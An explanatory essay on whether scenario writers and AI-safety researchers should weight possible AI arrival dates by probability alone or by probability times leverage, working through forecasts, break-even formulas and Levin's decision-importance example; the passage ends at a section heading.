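# Choosing AI scenarios by probability or by influence: how much weight should early arrival dates get?

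## Two ways to decide which arrival dates scenarios should cover

A scenario about advanced AI describes how the technology might develop and how companies, governments and the public might respond. Each scenario needs an arrival date, the year in which AI reaches some stated level of capability. Nobody knows that year, and writers can cover several possible dates but not all of them, so they must choose which to include.

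A scenario writer can give each arrival date attention in proportion to its probability, or in proportion to that probability multiplied by how much people acting now could change the outcome if AI arrived then. People who use the second rule usually give early dates more attention than their forecasts alone would justify. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether that is sensible, though mostly for research rather than scenario writing.

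### Few branches, many possible futures

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, adopted the word "scenario", an old term for a screenplay, for his stories about nuclear war. He reportedly liked it because it emphasised telling a story more than forecasting. Later planners defined the term in many different ways. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) compared the wording of 77 definitions from the planning literature and concluded that a scenario is a story about the future that depends on forces outside its users' control. It should be possible, plausible and internally consistent, and it belongs to a set of scenarios that differ from one another in meaningful ways. A scenario set is a group of futures meant to be read together, and each future in it is a branch.

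Spaniol and Rowland drew mostly on a school of planning that developed at the oil company Shell. In that school, a good scenario must be plausible, meaning that its causes and effects fit together, but planners need not assign it a probability. Other schools work from probable or preferred futures. Both of the rules above start from a probability, so a planner trained in the Shell tradition might reject both without considering which is better.

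A set of scenarios usually contains only two to four futures, according to *Scenarios Overview*, a short introduction for planners. *Scenarios*, a UK government worksheet for facilitators, explains the common "2x2" method, in which a group picks two uncertainties, imagines two extremes of each, and combines them into four futures.

Planners stop at about four scenarios because each added uncertainty multiplies the number of possible combinations. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI strategy, describes two examples. Hua and Belfield studied how well EU competition law would hold up under different courses of AI development. Their variables combine in 486 ways, and they examined the variables mostly one at a time. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties with a total of 47 possible values, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts,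 used a computer to look for clusters in the answers, and arrived at four scenarios.

The branches have to cover the other uncertainties as well as the arrival date. In an example that Convergence Analysis cites, the economist Anton Korinek used all three of his branches for the arrival date: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people in every area) in about 20 years, and artificial general intelligence in about five years. A writer who also wants to show what happens if making AI safe turns out to be easy, moderately hard or very hard would need nine branches (three dates times three levels of difficulty), which is more than double the usual maximum. With four branches and only two levels of difficulty, there is room for two dates.

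Choosing an arrival date also settles much else about a scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, compares three years in which AI might take over all the research and engineering that improves AI: 2027, 2035 and 2045. In its 2027 case, one of today's leading American laboratories very probably reaches that point first, and the world is much like the present one, with no binding international agreements on AI. By 2035, China has a substantial chance of being ahead, today's leading companies may have lost their place, and society has had most of a decade to get used to AI at roughly the current level. In its 2045 case, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. A writer who leaves out the late date therefore leaves out most of the scenarios in which China leads.

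### What a timeline looks like

A person's "timelines" are their beliefs about the arrival date, which depends on what is supposed to arrive. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) lists several candidates, including the automation of AI research, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and artificial general intelligence. Two common thresholds are automated AI R&D and transformative AI. Automated AI R&D is the point at which AI systems can do all the research and engineering that improves AI. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of scientific progress. One could come years before the other, so a date is hard to interpret without its threshold.

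The second thing to ask for is a distribution, which shows how probable the person thinks each arrival year is. These distributions tend to be right-skewed, meaning that they rise steeply to a peak, often only a few years away, and then fall slowly into a long tail. They have this shape because arrival can't be earlier than the present, but progress might stall for decades.

In a right-skewed distribution of arrival dates, the mode (the single most likely year) comes before the median (the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely), so the forecaster thinks AI will probably not have arrived by the most likely year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AI early, made such a forecast in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival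 by then. His median was 2030, and he gave more than a 10% chance to dates after 2050.

That oddity often leads people to misunderstand each other. Two people with identical beliefs can name different years because one is quoting the mode and the other the median. One can say that the most likely year is very close, the other that AI will probably arrive after that year, and both are right. Forecasts also differ because people set different thresholds for what counts as arrival. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin, in an interview in the summer of 2026, that his median was 2038 and that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. He was referring to AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of science, so part of the eight-year gap between his median and Kokotajlo's comes from their different thresholds.

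Any single year far out in the tail has a low probability, perhaps a few per cent, so a scenario branch set in 2035 has to represent a range of years around it. The writer chooses how wide that range is. The branch may be the most likely of the set if it covers 2031 to 2040, but probably not if it covers only 2034 to 2036. The labels "short", "medium" and "long" timelines leave the same choice unstated, so they need years attached. Forethought uses them to mean 2027, 2035 and 2045.

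### The two rules

The second rule also depends on leverage, which is how much a given actor's effort can be expected to improve the outcome if AI arrives at a given date. Many people in this debate take improvement to mean a lower risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, but the definition allows for other goals. The date at which leverage is highest can differ between actors, such as a foundation with a billion dollars and a researcher with a few spare hours.

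Neglectedness, tractability and lead time all affect leverage. The less effort others devote to a problem, the more extra effort tends to add. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of effort produces. Lead time, the years between starting a project and its having an effect, can eliminate leverage, since a project that needs six years cannot help if AI arrives in two. Field-building (recruiting, training and organising people so that a field can do more later) is the standard example of work with a long lead time.

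Suppose a small research group puts 20% on automated AI R&D arriving early (around 2027), 50% on middle (around 2035) and 30% on late (around 2045). It has 100 days of work to divide among the three. These numbers are invented.

Under probability-weighted allocation it simply copies its beliefs: 20 days preparing for early arrival, 50 for middle, 30 for late.

Under leverage-weighted allocation, the group first asks where a day's work would do the most good. Suppose it decides that a day aimed at early arrival would help three times as much, if AI did come early, as a day aimed at either other date would if that date proved right. The early date's weight triples, so the 100 days now split into about 43 for early arrival and 36 and 21 for the other two dates. Early arrival now gets the largest share instead of the smallest, even though the group has not changed its estimate of when AI will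 arrive.

The preference for early dates comes from a belief about where leverage is high, not from the second rule itself, and most of the argument is about that belief. If the group had decided that its work would count twice as much in the middle period as in either of the other two, the split would have been about 13, 67 and 20, and early arrival would have received less weight than its probability alone would give it.

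The example also separates three things that are easily confused: how likely a date is, how much effort to spend on it, and how many pages or branches it gets in a published set. The first is a belief about the world, and the other two are decisions. A sensible person can spend 43% of the effort on a possibility rated at 20%, much as a household buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. The same group might publish four branches, one of them early, or a single long story set entirely in the early period, as with *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario whose title contains a year earlier than its lead author's own median. Either choice would be consistent with the group's 20%, though a reader who saw only the single story might not guess that figure.

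Days of work are also easier than branches to divide among arrival dates. A group with 100 days can spend 13 of them on one date, but it can give a date 13% of a three-branch set only by making that branch very short. If the branches are equally long, each date included gets a third of the space and the rest get nothing. A writer who follows a peaked distribution too closely might also set the branches in 2028, 2029 and 2030, where the curve is highest, and fail the requirement that the members of a set differ in a way that matters.

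### Where the question came from

The discussion goes back to Ord's July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and Ord asked which kinds of work against them to do early and which to leave for later. He was thinking in terms of decades. In a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, the median estimate of the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely had been 2040, and the leading AI researchers in the sample had said 2050.

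The following year, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at that institute, asked which arrival dates the work should aim at, whereas Ord had asked when to do it (*Allocating risk mitigation across time*, 2015). He answered by multiplying the probability of each case by the good that a little extra effort would do in it. This is the leverage-weighted rule, though he didn't call it that. His "soon" case was roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and his "later" case covered the five decades or so after that. Counted from 2015, "soon" ran to 2035, the year Forethought now uses for medium timelines. He wrote that almost everyone at the time thought the later period was much more likely.

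On 5 November 2020, Kokotajlo, writing as kokotajlod (2020), posted *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where much of this debate takes place. He wrote that his timelines had been shortening and that he and many colleagues were rethinking their priorities. He asked for general reasons, apart from probability, to favour plans for short or long timelines. He offered neglectedness as a possible example and said he was very unsure how the considerations balanced.

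The debate resumed in 2026, when the early dates were no longer decades away. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published its note on 22 January and labelled it rough. Ord returned to the subject in March, arguing for planning around a whole distribution of arrival dates instead of a single year. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has been the most prominent defender of giving short timelines extra weight. On 11 June, tlevin published a post with a worked example based on Greenblatt's estimates.

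These writers belong to a small circle, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Cotton-Barratt thanked Ord for conversations and comments, and eleven years later Forethought thanked Cotton-Barratt for comments. They have also nearly always been discussing how to allocate work, money and careers. None of the pieces from 2014 to 2026 named here was written to advise scenario writers on which dates to depict.

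## Calculating the two allocations

Both rules come from the same formula. Write P(t) for the probability that AI arrives at date t, and L(t) for an actor's leverage if it does. The share of attention that date t receives, or its weight, is

weight of t = P(t) × L(t) ÷ Σ [P(s) × L(s)]

where Σ means adding up the product for every date s under consideration. Dividing by that total makes the shares add up to 100%.

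If leverage is the same at every date, it cancels out and each date's share equals its probability. Probability-weighted allocation is therefore a special case of leverage-weighted allocation. Anyone who allocates by probability alone is acting as though leverage did not vary, even though the method can look neutral because it requires no opinion about leverage.

Only the ratios between leverages matter, so an actor does not need to measure how much a day's work improves the future, which nobody can do. The actor can set leverage at one date to 1 and express the others as multiples of it, which is why published examples use the term "multipliers". A multiplier of 2 for 2028 means that, if AI arrives in 2028, a day of work aimed at that date does twice as much good as a day aimed at the reference date would do if AI arrived then.

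L(t) is the leverage of date t, assuming AI arrives then. Lowering it because AI probably won't arrive then counts the probability twice, once in P and once in L.

A "date" is nearly always a band of years, and its leverage is the average over those years, weighted by probability. A band such as "after 2036" combines an arrival in 2037, which today's work might still affect, with one in 2080.

### A break-even test for early arrival

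The most common objection to concentrating on early arrival is that AI will probably arrive later. The formula shows how strong this objection is.

Divide the future into two bands, early and later. Early arrival has probability p and later arrival has probability 1−p. Let r be the leverage ratio, meaning leverage if AI arrives early divided by average leverage across all the later dates. The early share is then

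p × r ÷ (p × r + 1 − p)

which is more than half whenever p × r is greater than 1 − p. Early arrival therefore deserves most of the attention only if

r > (1 − p) ÷ p

For early arrival to get more than half the attention, the leverage ratio has to exceed 4 at p = 20%. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution put the chance of arrival before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029 at about 28%, and at that probability the ratio has to exceed 2.6. At 50% it only has to exceed 1, so early arrival gets half the attention even with no leverage advantage.

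The reply that later arrival is more probable is therefore a good one, but it only determines the threshold that the leverage ratio must meet. For the research group with 100 days of work, early arrival had a probability of 20% and a leverage ratio of only 3, which was below the threshold. It still received more than double the share that its probability alone would give.

The bar also falls faster when p is low. It drops from 19 to 9 as p rises from 5% to 10%, but only from 1.2 to 1 as p rises from 45% to 50%. Two people with similar forecasts who both think early arrival is unlikely can therefore need very different arguments about leverage.

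Half is an arbitrary target, and using odds makes it easy to test others. Multiplying the odds of early arrival by the leverage ratio gives the ratio in which to divide attention between early and later arrival. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. With a leverage ratio of 2, that becomes 2 to 4, so early arrival gets a third of the attention. For it to get a quarter, the leverage ratio needs to be only about 1.3.

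Anyone who uses the test has to decide where "early" ends before estimating the leverage ratio. A later cut-off raises p and lowers the ratio the test requires, but it also includes years when leverage may be less unusual, so a ratio estimated for arrival by 2028 can't be assumed to hold for arrival by 2031. The ratio compares early arrival with arrival at all later dates, including remote ones, so someone who thinks leverage is three times as high before 2029 as in the early 2030s, and lower still after that, has a ratio above 3.

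### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. In March 2026, he gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between three and 100 years from then. He put the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five, so his break-even ratio for arrival by early 2031 is 4. His range implies about a 10% chance of arrival by early 2029, which makes the ratio for that date 9.

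According to tlevin, Greenblatt's forecasts for the full automation of AI R&D are roughly 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031, which give break-even ratios of 3 and 1. Greenblatt had recently raised his probability for the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026). His main reason was the performance of AI systems on very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. He warned that his guesses were unstable. The revision lowered the break-even ratio from 5.7 to about 2.4, although nothing in it concerned leverage.

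The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, publishes new forecasts every few months and uses several thresholds. The easiest to reach is the Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this threshold from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

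Those medians are about two years apart, but the dates by which the same three people were 90% confident of an Automated Coder span 40 years: April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. This spread affects the leverage ratio as well as the probabilities. For Kokotajlo, "later than the median" mostly meant 2028 to 2030, when the world might look much as it does at the median. For Lifland, it included several decades, and work done now might have very little influence in most of them. Two people could therefore agree about leverage in every year and still need different ratios for the test.

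In November the group's forecasts moved much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder threshold, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer a staff of only AI researchers to the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the authors now expect it in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027 fall between 35% and 65%.

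Most of the change came from a single report. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had therefore sped up progress 1.7 times, which even in Kokotajlo's model had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then extended several trends. A straight-line extension of the recent pace put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, and an extension of the productivity gains reported by staff put it in mid-2028. They published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the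 main conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra drew a similar lesson in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra also noted that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both started from METR's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

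Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, read the same report and thought the shift was in the right direction. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028, even if nobody slowed development down. He also worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. In his view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and also if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

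Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had been more confident well before METR's report. In May he put the chance of AI being capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026), which cites the news site Axios.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with very good forecasting records), gives much later dates. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave artificial general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a median date of 2050 and a 25% chance of arrival by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

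The assumption in the middle of that forecast is easy to miss. To use the figures in the formula, one has to multiply them by the 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which pushes the overall median to somewhere in the later 2050s. (The result is approximate, since it combines the medians of two separate questions.)

| Forecaster | Threshold | Arrival by | Probability | Leverage ratio needed for half the attention |
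|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI | Early 2031 | About 20% | 4 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI R&D | September 2028 | 25% | 3 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI R&D | March 2031 | 50% | 1 |
| Clark | Fully autonomous AI R&D | End of 2028 | Over 60% | Below 0.7 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Somewhat over 1 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2027 | Over 50% | Below 1 |
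| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% | 1.9 to 0.5 |
| LEAP experts | Artificial general intelligence | 2039 | About 20% | 4 |

The table gives the same ratio for Ord and the panel, but for dates eight years apart. The panel's probability of arrival by 2031 must be lower than 20%. If it were 5%, the required ratio would be 19.

Different definitions explain some of that gap. The panel's threshold requires a commercially available system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. A company could automate its own research years before all these conditions were met, and much of what people hope to influence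 might already have happened by then.

The panel's dates may also be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Errors about the next few months don't translate directly into errors about 2050, because the last steps to full automation could be slow even if the earlier ones were quick. But they are a reason to adjust the panel's median, and the panel also answered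 six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project's figures need an adjustment in the other direction, because they are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development much, and a planner has to allow for a slowdown. If someone gives early arrival a 50% probability on that condition, and sees a one-in-five chance of a slowdown long enough to push arrival past the cut-off, the probability falls to 40% and the ratio needed rises from 1 to 1.5.

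The reply that "probability lies later" no longer works against the AI Futures Project, given the group's own forecast. The group can give the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 most of its attention without assuming that leverage is unusually high. The reply still applies to someone with Ord's forecast, who would need leverage to be four times as high to justify the same focus, and it applies much more strongly to someone who accepts the panel's forecast.

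### Levin's calculation

Trevor Levin, who posts as tlevin, argued that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen. In June 2026, he worked through an example that replaces the arrival probability with "decision importance", the share of those decisions, weighted by how much they matter, that falls in each period.

People make the decisions that shape how AI turns out both before and after any milestone. A plan can therefore be useful even if its benefits come after a forecast arrival date, though people often treat such dates as deadlines. Levin thinks some of these decisions have probably been made already. Others will come shortly before or after the first AI that could cause human extinction. If people get past that danger, they will still have to decide how to use AI to improve, secure or expand civilisation, and those decisions may be among the most important.

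Decision importance can therefore come later than arrival. Suppose companies were certain to automate AI R&D in 2028, and 40% of the important decisions fell before the end of that year and 60% in the next four years. The period before 2029 would then have 100% of the arrival probability but only 40% of the decision importance. A person who became useful at the start of 2029 would have missed the arrival but still be in time for the remaining 60% of the decisions.

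Greenblatt's numbers have the same pattern. He gave a bit less than a 30% chance of full AI R&D automation before 2029. When Levin asked him about decision importance, Greenblatt endorsed weights of roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% after 2036.

Levin then gave the years before 2029 a multiplier of 3, the two middle periods 1, and the years after 2036 one third. He favored the earlier years because few people work on the problem yet and because work for the near future can aim at known companies and technology.

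| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–32 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–36 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each product by that total gives its share. The period with the least decision importance gets the largest share, and the period with the most gets the smallest.

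The years before 2029 still get less than half of the allocation. The average multiplier across the three later periods is about 0.69, so Levin's leverage ratio is about 4.4, below the 5.7 needed to break even at a 15% probability. He would have needed an early-period multiplier of about 3.9 to reach 50%.

Using decision importance instead of arrival probability makes a big difference. With the same leverage ratio of 4.4, Greenblatt's arrival probability of just under 30% would give the years before 2029 more than 60% of the attention. To interpret the 44% figure, a reader has to know which of the two quantities went into it.

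The multipliers are the weakest part of the calculation. Levin took them from a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving (CG), a large funder of AI safety work then called Open Philanthropy. He used the median answers to what he called "a slightly different question", described the method as crude, and said the numbers could be totally wrong. He thought the arguments for a stronger tilt were about as good as those for a weaker one. The survey also dates from a time when the end of 2028 was at least four years away, compared with two years by December 2026.

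Multipliers are also hard to combine with decision importance because they depend on when AI arrives, while decision importance depends on when people make decisions. Levin applies the multiplier of 3 to "pre-2029 worlds". If companies automate AI R&D in 2028 and governments make the crucial decisions about it in 2030, those decisions get a multiplier of 1, even though AI arrived early and the field had little time to grow. A more careful calculation would estimate decision importance separately for each arrival date, apply that date's multiplier, and then total the results by year. It would probably give the early 2030s more than 24%.

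### The master's degree

Levin applied these numbers to a career choice. A person can start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the person 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036 and make no difference after that. Otherwise, the person's effect is the same every year.

The calculation starts with a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033. Without the degree, the person has seven years of work before then. With it, the person has five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven years, so the two options tie.

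Using a distribution of arrival dates instead of a single date breaks the tie and puts the degree slightly ahead. Levin used four-year blocks that roughly match presidential terms, because policy careers often follow those terms.

The degree's advantage grows when the years are weighted by decision importance. A person who studies loses any influence over the 15% of decision importance that falls before 2029. They are then 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036, which holds 45% of decision importance, so they gain 18 points (40% of 45). The years after 2036 don't affect the comparison because the person is equally effective then either way. The degree therefore has a net gain of 3 points.

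Adding the multipliers reverses the answer. The loss from missing the years before 2029 triples from 15 to 45, while the gain stays at 18. Under these weights, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness for the gain to match the loss.

A multiplier well below 3 is enough to reverse the choice, though. The two options tie at 1.2, and anything higher favours starting work now. The multiplier for the years after 2036 greatly affects the 44/24/19/13 split but has no effect on this choice. Someone facing this decision can therefore ignore most of the argument about exact weights and ask only whether the next two years deserve even a little extra weight.

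Levin did not conclude that nobody should get a master's degree, and his assumptions leave out much that would matter to a real applicant. Waiting two years to finish a degree is also less risky than doing research aimed directly at a later arrival. The degree stays useful if AI does not arrive before 2029, whereas the researchers have to guess what the technology and the companies will look like by then.

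### How much the multipliers matter

Applying different multipliers to the same decision importance gives very different allocations. The last column shows the gain from the master's degree against its cost, calculated as above.

| Multipliers, in order of period | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 | Degree: gain against cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 18 to 15, study |
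| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 18 to 45, work |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 35% | 19% | 15% | 31% | 18 to 45, work |
| 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% | 18 to 22.5, work |
| 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 8% | 27% | 22% | 43% | 18 to 7.5, study |

Levin's multipliers increase the early period's share in two ways. Tripling the early period's weight alone raises its share from 15% to 35%, and cutting the last period's weight to a third adds another nine points. A person might accept only one of these adjustments. For example, they might think that the next two years are unusually important and that work done now will still have a normal effect on decisions in the 2040s.

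The weaker multipliers of 1.5 and 2/3 still shift weight toward earlier dates, as Levin argues, but the four periods come out nearly level, with the years after 2036 slightly ahead. Four equally long branches, one per period, would roughly match these weights, whereas Levin's own weights would justify nearly two early branches out of four.

Someone who thinks two years is too short for new work to do much might use a multiplier of 0.5 for the early period. They would then give the years before 2029 about 8% of their attention, which is around half of those years' share of decision importance and less than a fifth of the share Levin gives them. All these allocations assume the same timing for the important decisions, so the range from 8% to 44% comes only from different beliefs about leverage.

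Changing the forecast also changes the result. Greenblatt gave his figures before METR's November report. If the decision importance of the years before 2029 doubled from 15% to 30% and the other periods shrank in proportion, the early period would get 65% under Levin's multipliers.

### Why not put everything on one date

The formula spreads attention across dates. If the years before 2029 have the highest weight, it isn't obvious why anyone should do this instead of spending every day on those years.

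If returns were constant, it would be right to aim all the work at one date. Constant returns means that the hundredth day of work aimed at a date does as much good as the first, so the date where another day does the most good never changes.

An all-or-nothing rule can also give different answers depending on how the years are grouped and which multipliers are used. In Levin's calculation, the product is 45 for the period before 2029, 25 for 2029–32 and 20 for 2033–36. Merging 2029–32 with 2033–36 creates a period that ties with the earliest at 45, so redrawing the boundaries could change where an actor puts all their effort. Under the weaker multipliers of 1.5 and 2/3, the period after 2036 has the highest product, so all the effort would move from the earliest period to the latest.

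Usually, though, returns diminish. The first people to prepare for early arrival take the most useful projects, and those who follow choose from what is left. As more work goes into preparing for one date, each extra day of work adds less, until a day spent preparing for another date would do more good. The best division is the one where the last day of work on each date adds the same expected benefit.

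How widely to spread effort across dates depends on how fast the returns fall. A common assumption is that doubling the effort already spent on a date halves the value of the next day of work on it. Under that assumption, the best division is exactly the one the formula gives. If x(t) is the effort spent on date t, the expected value of another day of work on that date is proportional to P(t) × L(t) ÷ x(t). At the best division, this value must be equal for all dates, because otherwise moving a day of work from one date to another would help. It is equal only if x(t) is proportional to P(t) × L(t).

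The best shares depend on how quickly returns fall. If they fall more slowly, so that doubling the effort lowers the value of the next day by about 30%, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, and Levin's 44/24/19/13 becomes about 63/19/12/6. If they fall faster, so that doubling the effort cuts the value of the next day to a quarter, the shares are proportional to the square roots of the weights, or about 34/25/23/18. In both cases, the early period keeps the largest share and every period gets some effort.

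These divisions apply to everyone's combined effort. Suppose 44% were the right share for the years before 2029, and 60 of the 100 people in a field already worked on that period. The next person to join should then work on another period, even though the years before 2029 should have the most people overall. Levin wasn't sure that the AI safety field's actual distribution was far from his weights. Ord suspected that people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly towards early arrival and might have gone too far, but he thought governments, academics and civil society were hedging too little in that direction.

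The calculation can also count neglect twice. If the early multiplier of 3 partly reflects how few people now work on early arrival, it describes the value of adding a little more work today. That makes it a fair guide for the next person hired, but it overstates the value of early-arrival work when applied to the whole field, because the advantage shrinks as more people move into that work.

For the same reason, a large funder and a lone researcher can agree on every number and still act differently. The funder has enough money to use up the best opportunities for any one arrival date, so it should spread its grants across several dates. One researcher's 100 days add little to the total work aimed at any date, so returns barely fall between the first day and the last. The researcher can reasonably spend all 100 days on one date and leave the others to somebody else.

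## Why present actors may have more influence if AI arrives soon

Levin tripled the weight of the years before 2029 based on a survey that had asked a slightly different question. A multiplier that changes the answer so much needs better support. People who argue for such a multiplier usually cite neglectedness, predictability, access, concreteness or risk.

### Fewer workers before the deadline

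One extra person's work on making AI safe is a much larger part of the total if AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2040. The people already doing this work have about two more years if the date is 2028. They have about fourteen if it is 2040, and by then many people who now ignore the problem will have joined them.

That makes the work more valuable only if returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect diminishing returns when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Making AI safe might take a hundred years of researchers' work or a hundred thousand, so each doubling of the total effort has about the same chance of being the one that succeeds. Ten more years of work double the total if people have done ten so far, but barely increase it if they have done ten thousand. The value of a little extra work is therefore proportional to 1 ÷ x, where x is all the work done before the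 deadline.

He used this to compare his "soon" and "later" cases, and asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for the numbers. Their median estimates were that the soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these numbers makes extra work on the soon case about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though the soon case was less likely.

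Before weighting by probability, the leverage ratio is 15, and most of it comes from the factor of ten. Only five people estimated that factor, and their estimates ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the probabilities included and the other medians unchanged, the later case outweighs the soon case by about two to one if the factor is 1.4, while the soon case outweighs the later one by about ten to one if it is 30.

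Growth rates offer a rough check on the multiplier for neglectedness. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement that has supplied many AI safety researchers, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If safety work has always grown at that rate and continues to, the total done by the end of 2035 will be two to six times the total done by the end of 2027. By the end of 2045, it will be about six to 56 times the 2027 total. Neglectedness can therefore justify a multiplier of 3 for 2027 relative to 2035, but 2 or 5 would be equally defensible.

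Attention to AI risk is already rising, and whether this weakens the argument depends on when the extra work happens. Suppose people would have done 10 units of work by 2028 and 60 by 2035, a ratio of 6. A burst of interest that adds 30 units before 2028 and none afterwards raises the totals to 40 and 90, and the ratio drops to 2.25. But if interest keeps growing at a steady rate, the gap between the two totals widens, and early arrival stays relatively neglected even if the field seems busy.

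Writing from 2026 suggests that few people outside the AI safety field were preparing for early arrival, while many inside it were. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, thinks the world is not taking a near-term intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI ability once AI does the work of improving AI) very seriously, which gives outsized influence to the few who are. In Forethought's 2027 case, the US government makes no major investment in safety research. But Ord saw many more appeals for work aimed at very early arrival than at late arrival, and by November Mowshowitz was worried that some people were treating 2027 as the baseline. An official who starts preparing for early arrival therefore adds to a smaller existing effort than a safety researcher who does the same.

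The field's research also has gaps. One reader of Ord's essay, who thought the field was hedging badly, had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Present actors' influence may rise again if AI arrives very late. In Kokotajlo's 2020 thread, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, he suggested that a long delay would probably involve an "AI winter", in which progress stalls and interest collapses. People might then dismiss safety researchers as doomsayers. On that view, the field would be most crowded if AI arrived at an intermediate date.

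Cotton-Barratt's second model raises a more serious difficulty, because work done today can attract more workers later. Suppose that raising the total done so far by 1% also raises every future total by 1%. An extra 1% is worth the same whatever the total, so the deadline no longer matters, and leverage depends only on how much work each problem has already had. His colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had already had three times as much. The leverage ratio in favor of the earlier problem is then 3 instead of 15, and once the probabilities are included, work on the later problem is about 50% more valuable than work on the earlier one.

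He built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Neglectedness is therefore a better reason to finish a piece of technical research, which may not recruit anyone, than to teach a course.

### Known companies, methods and officials

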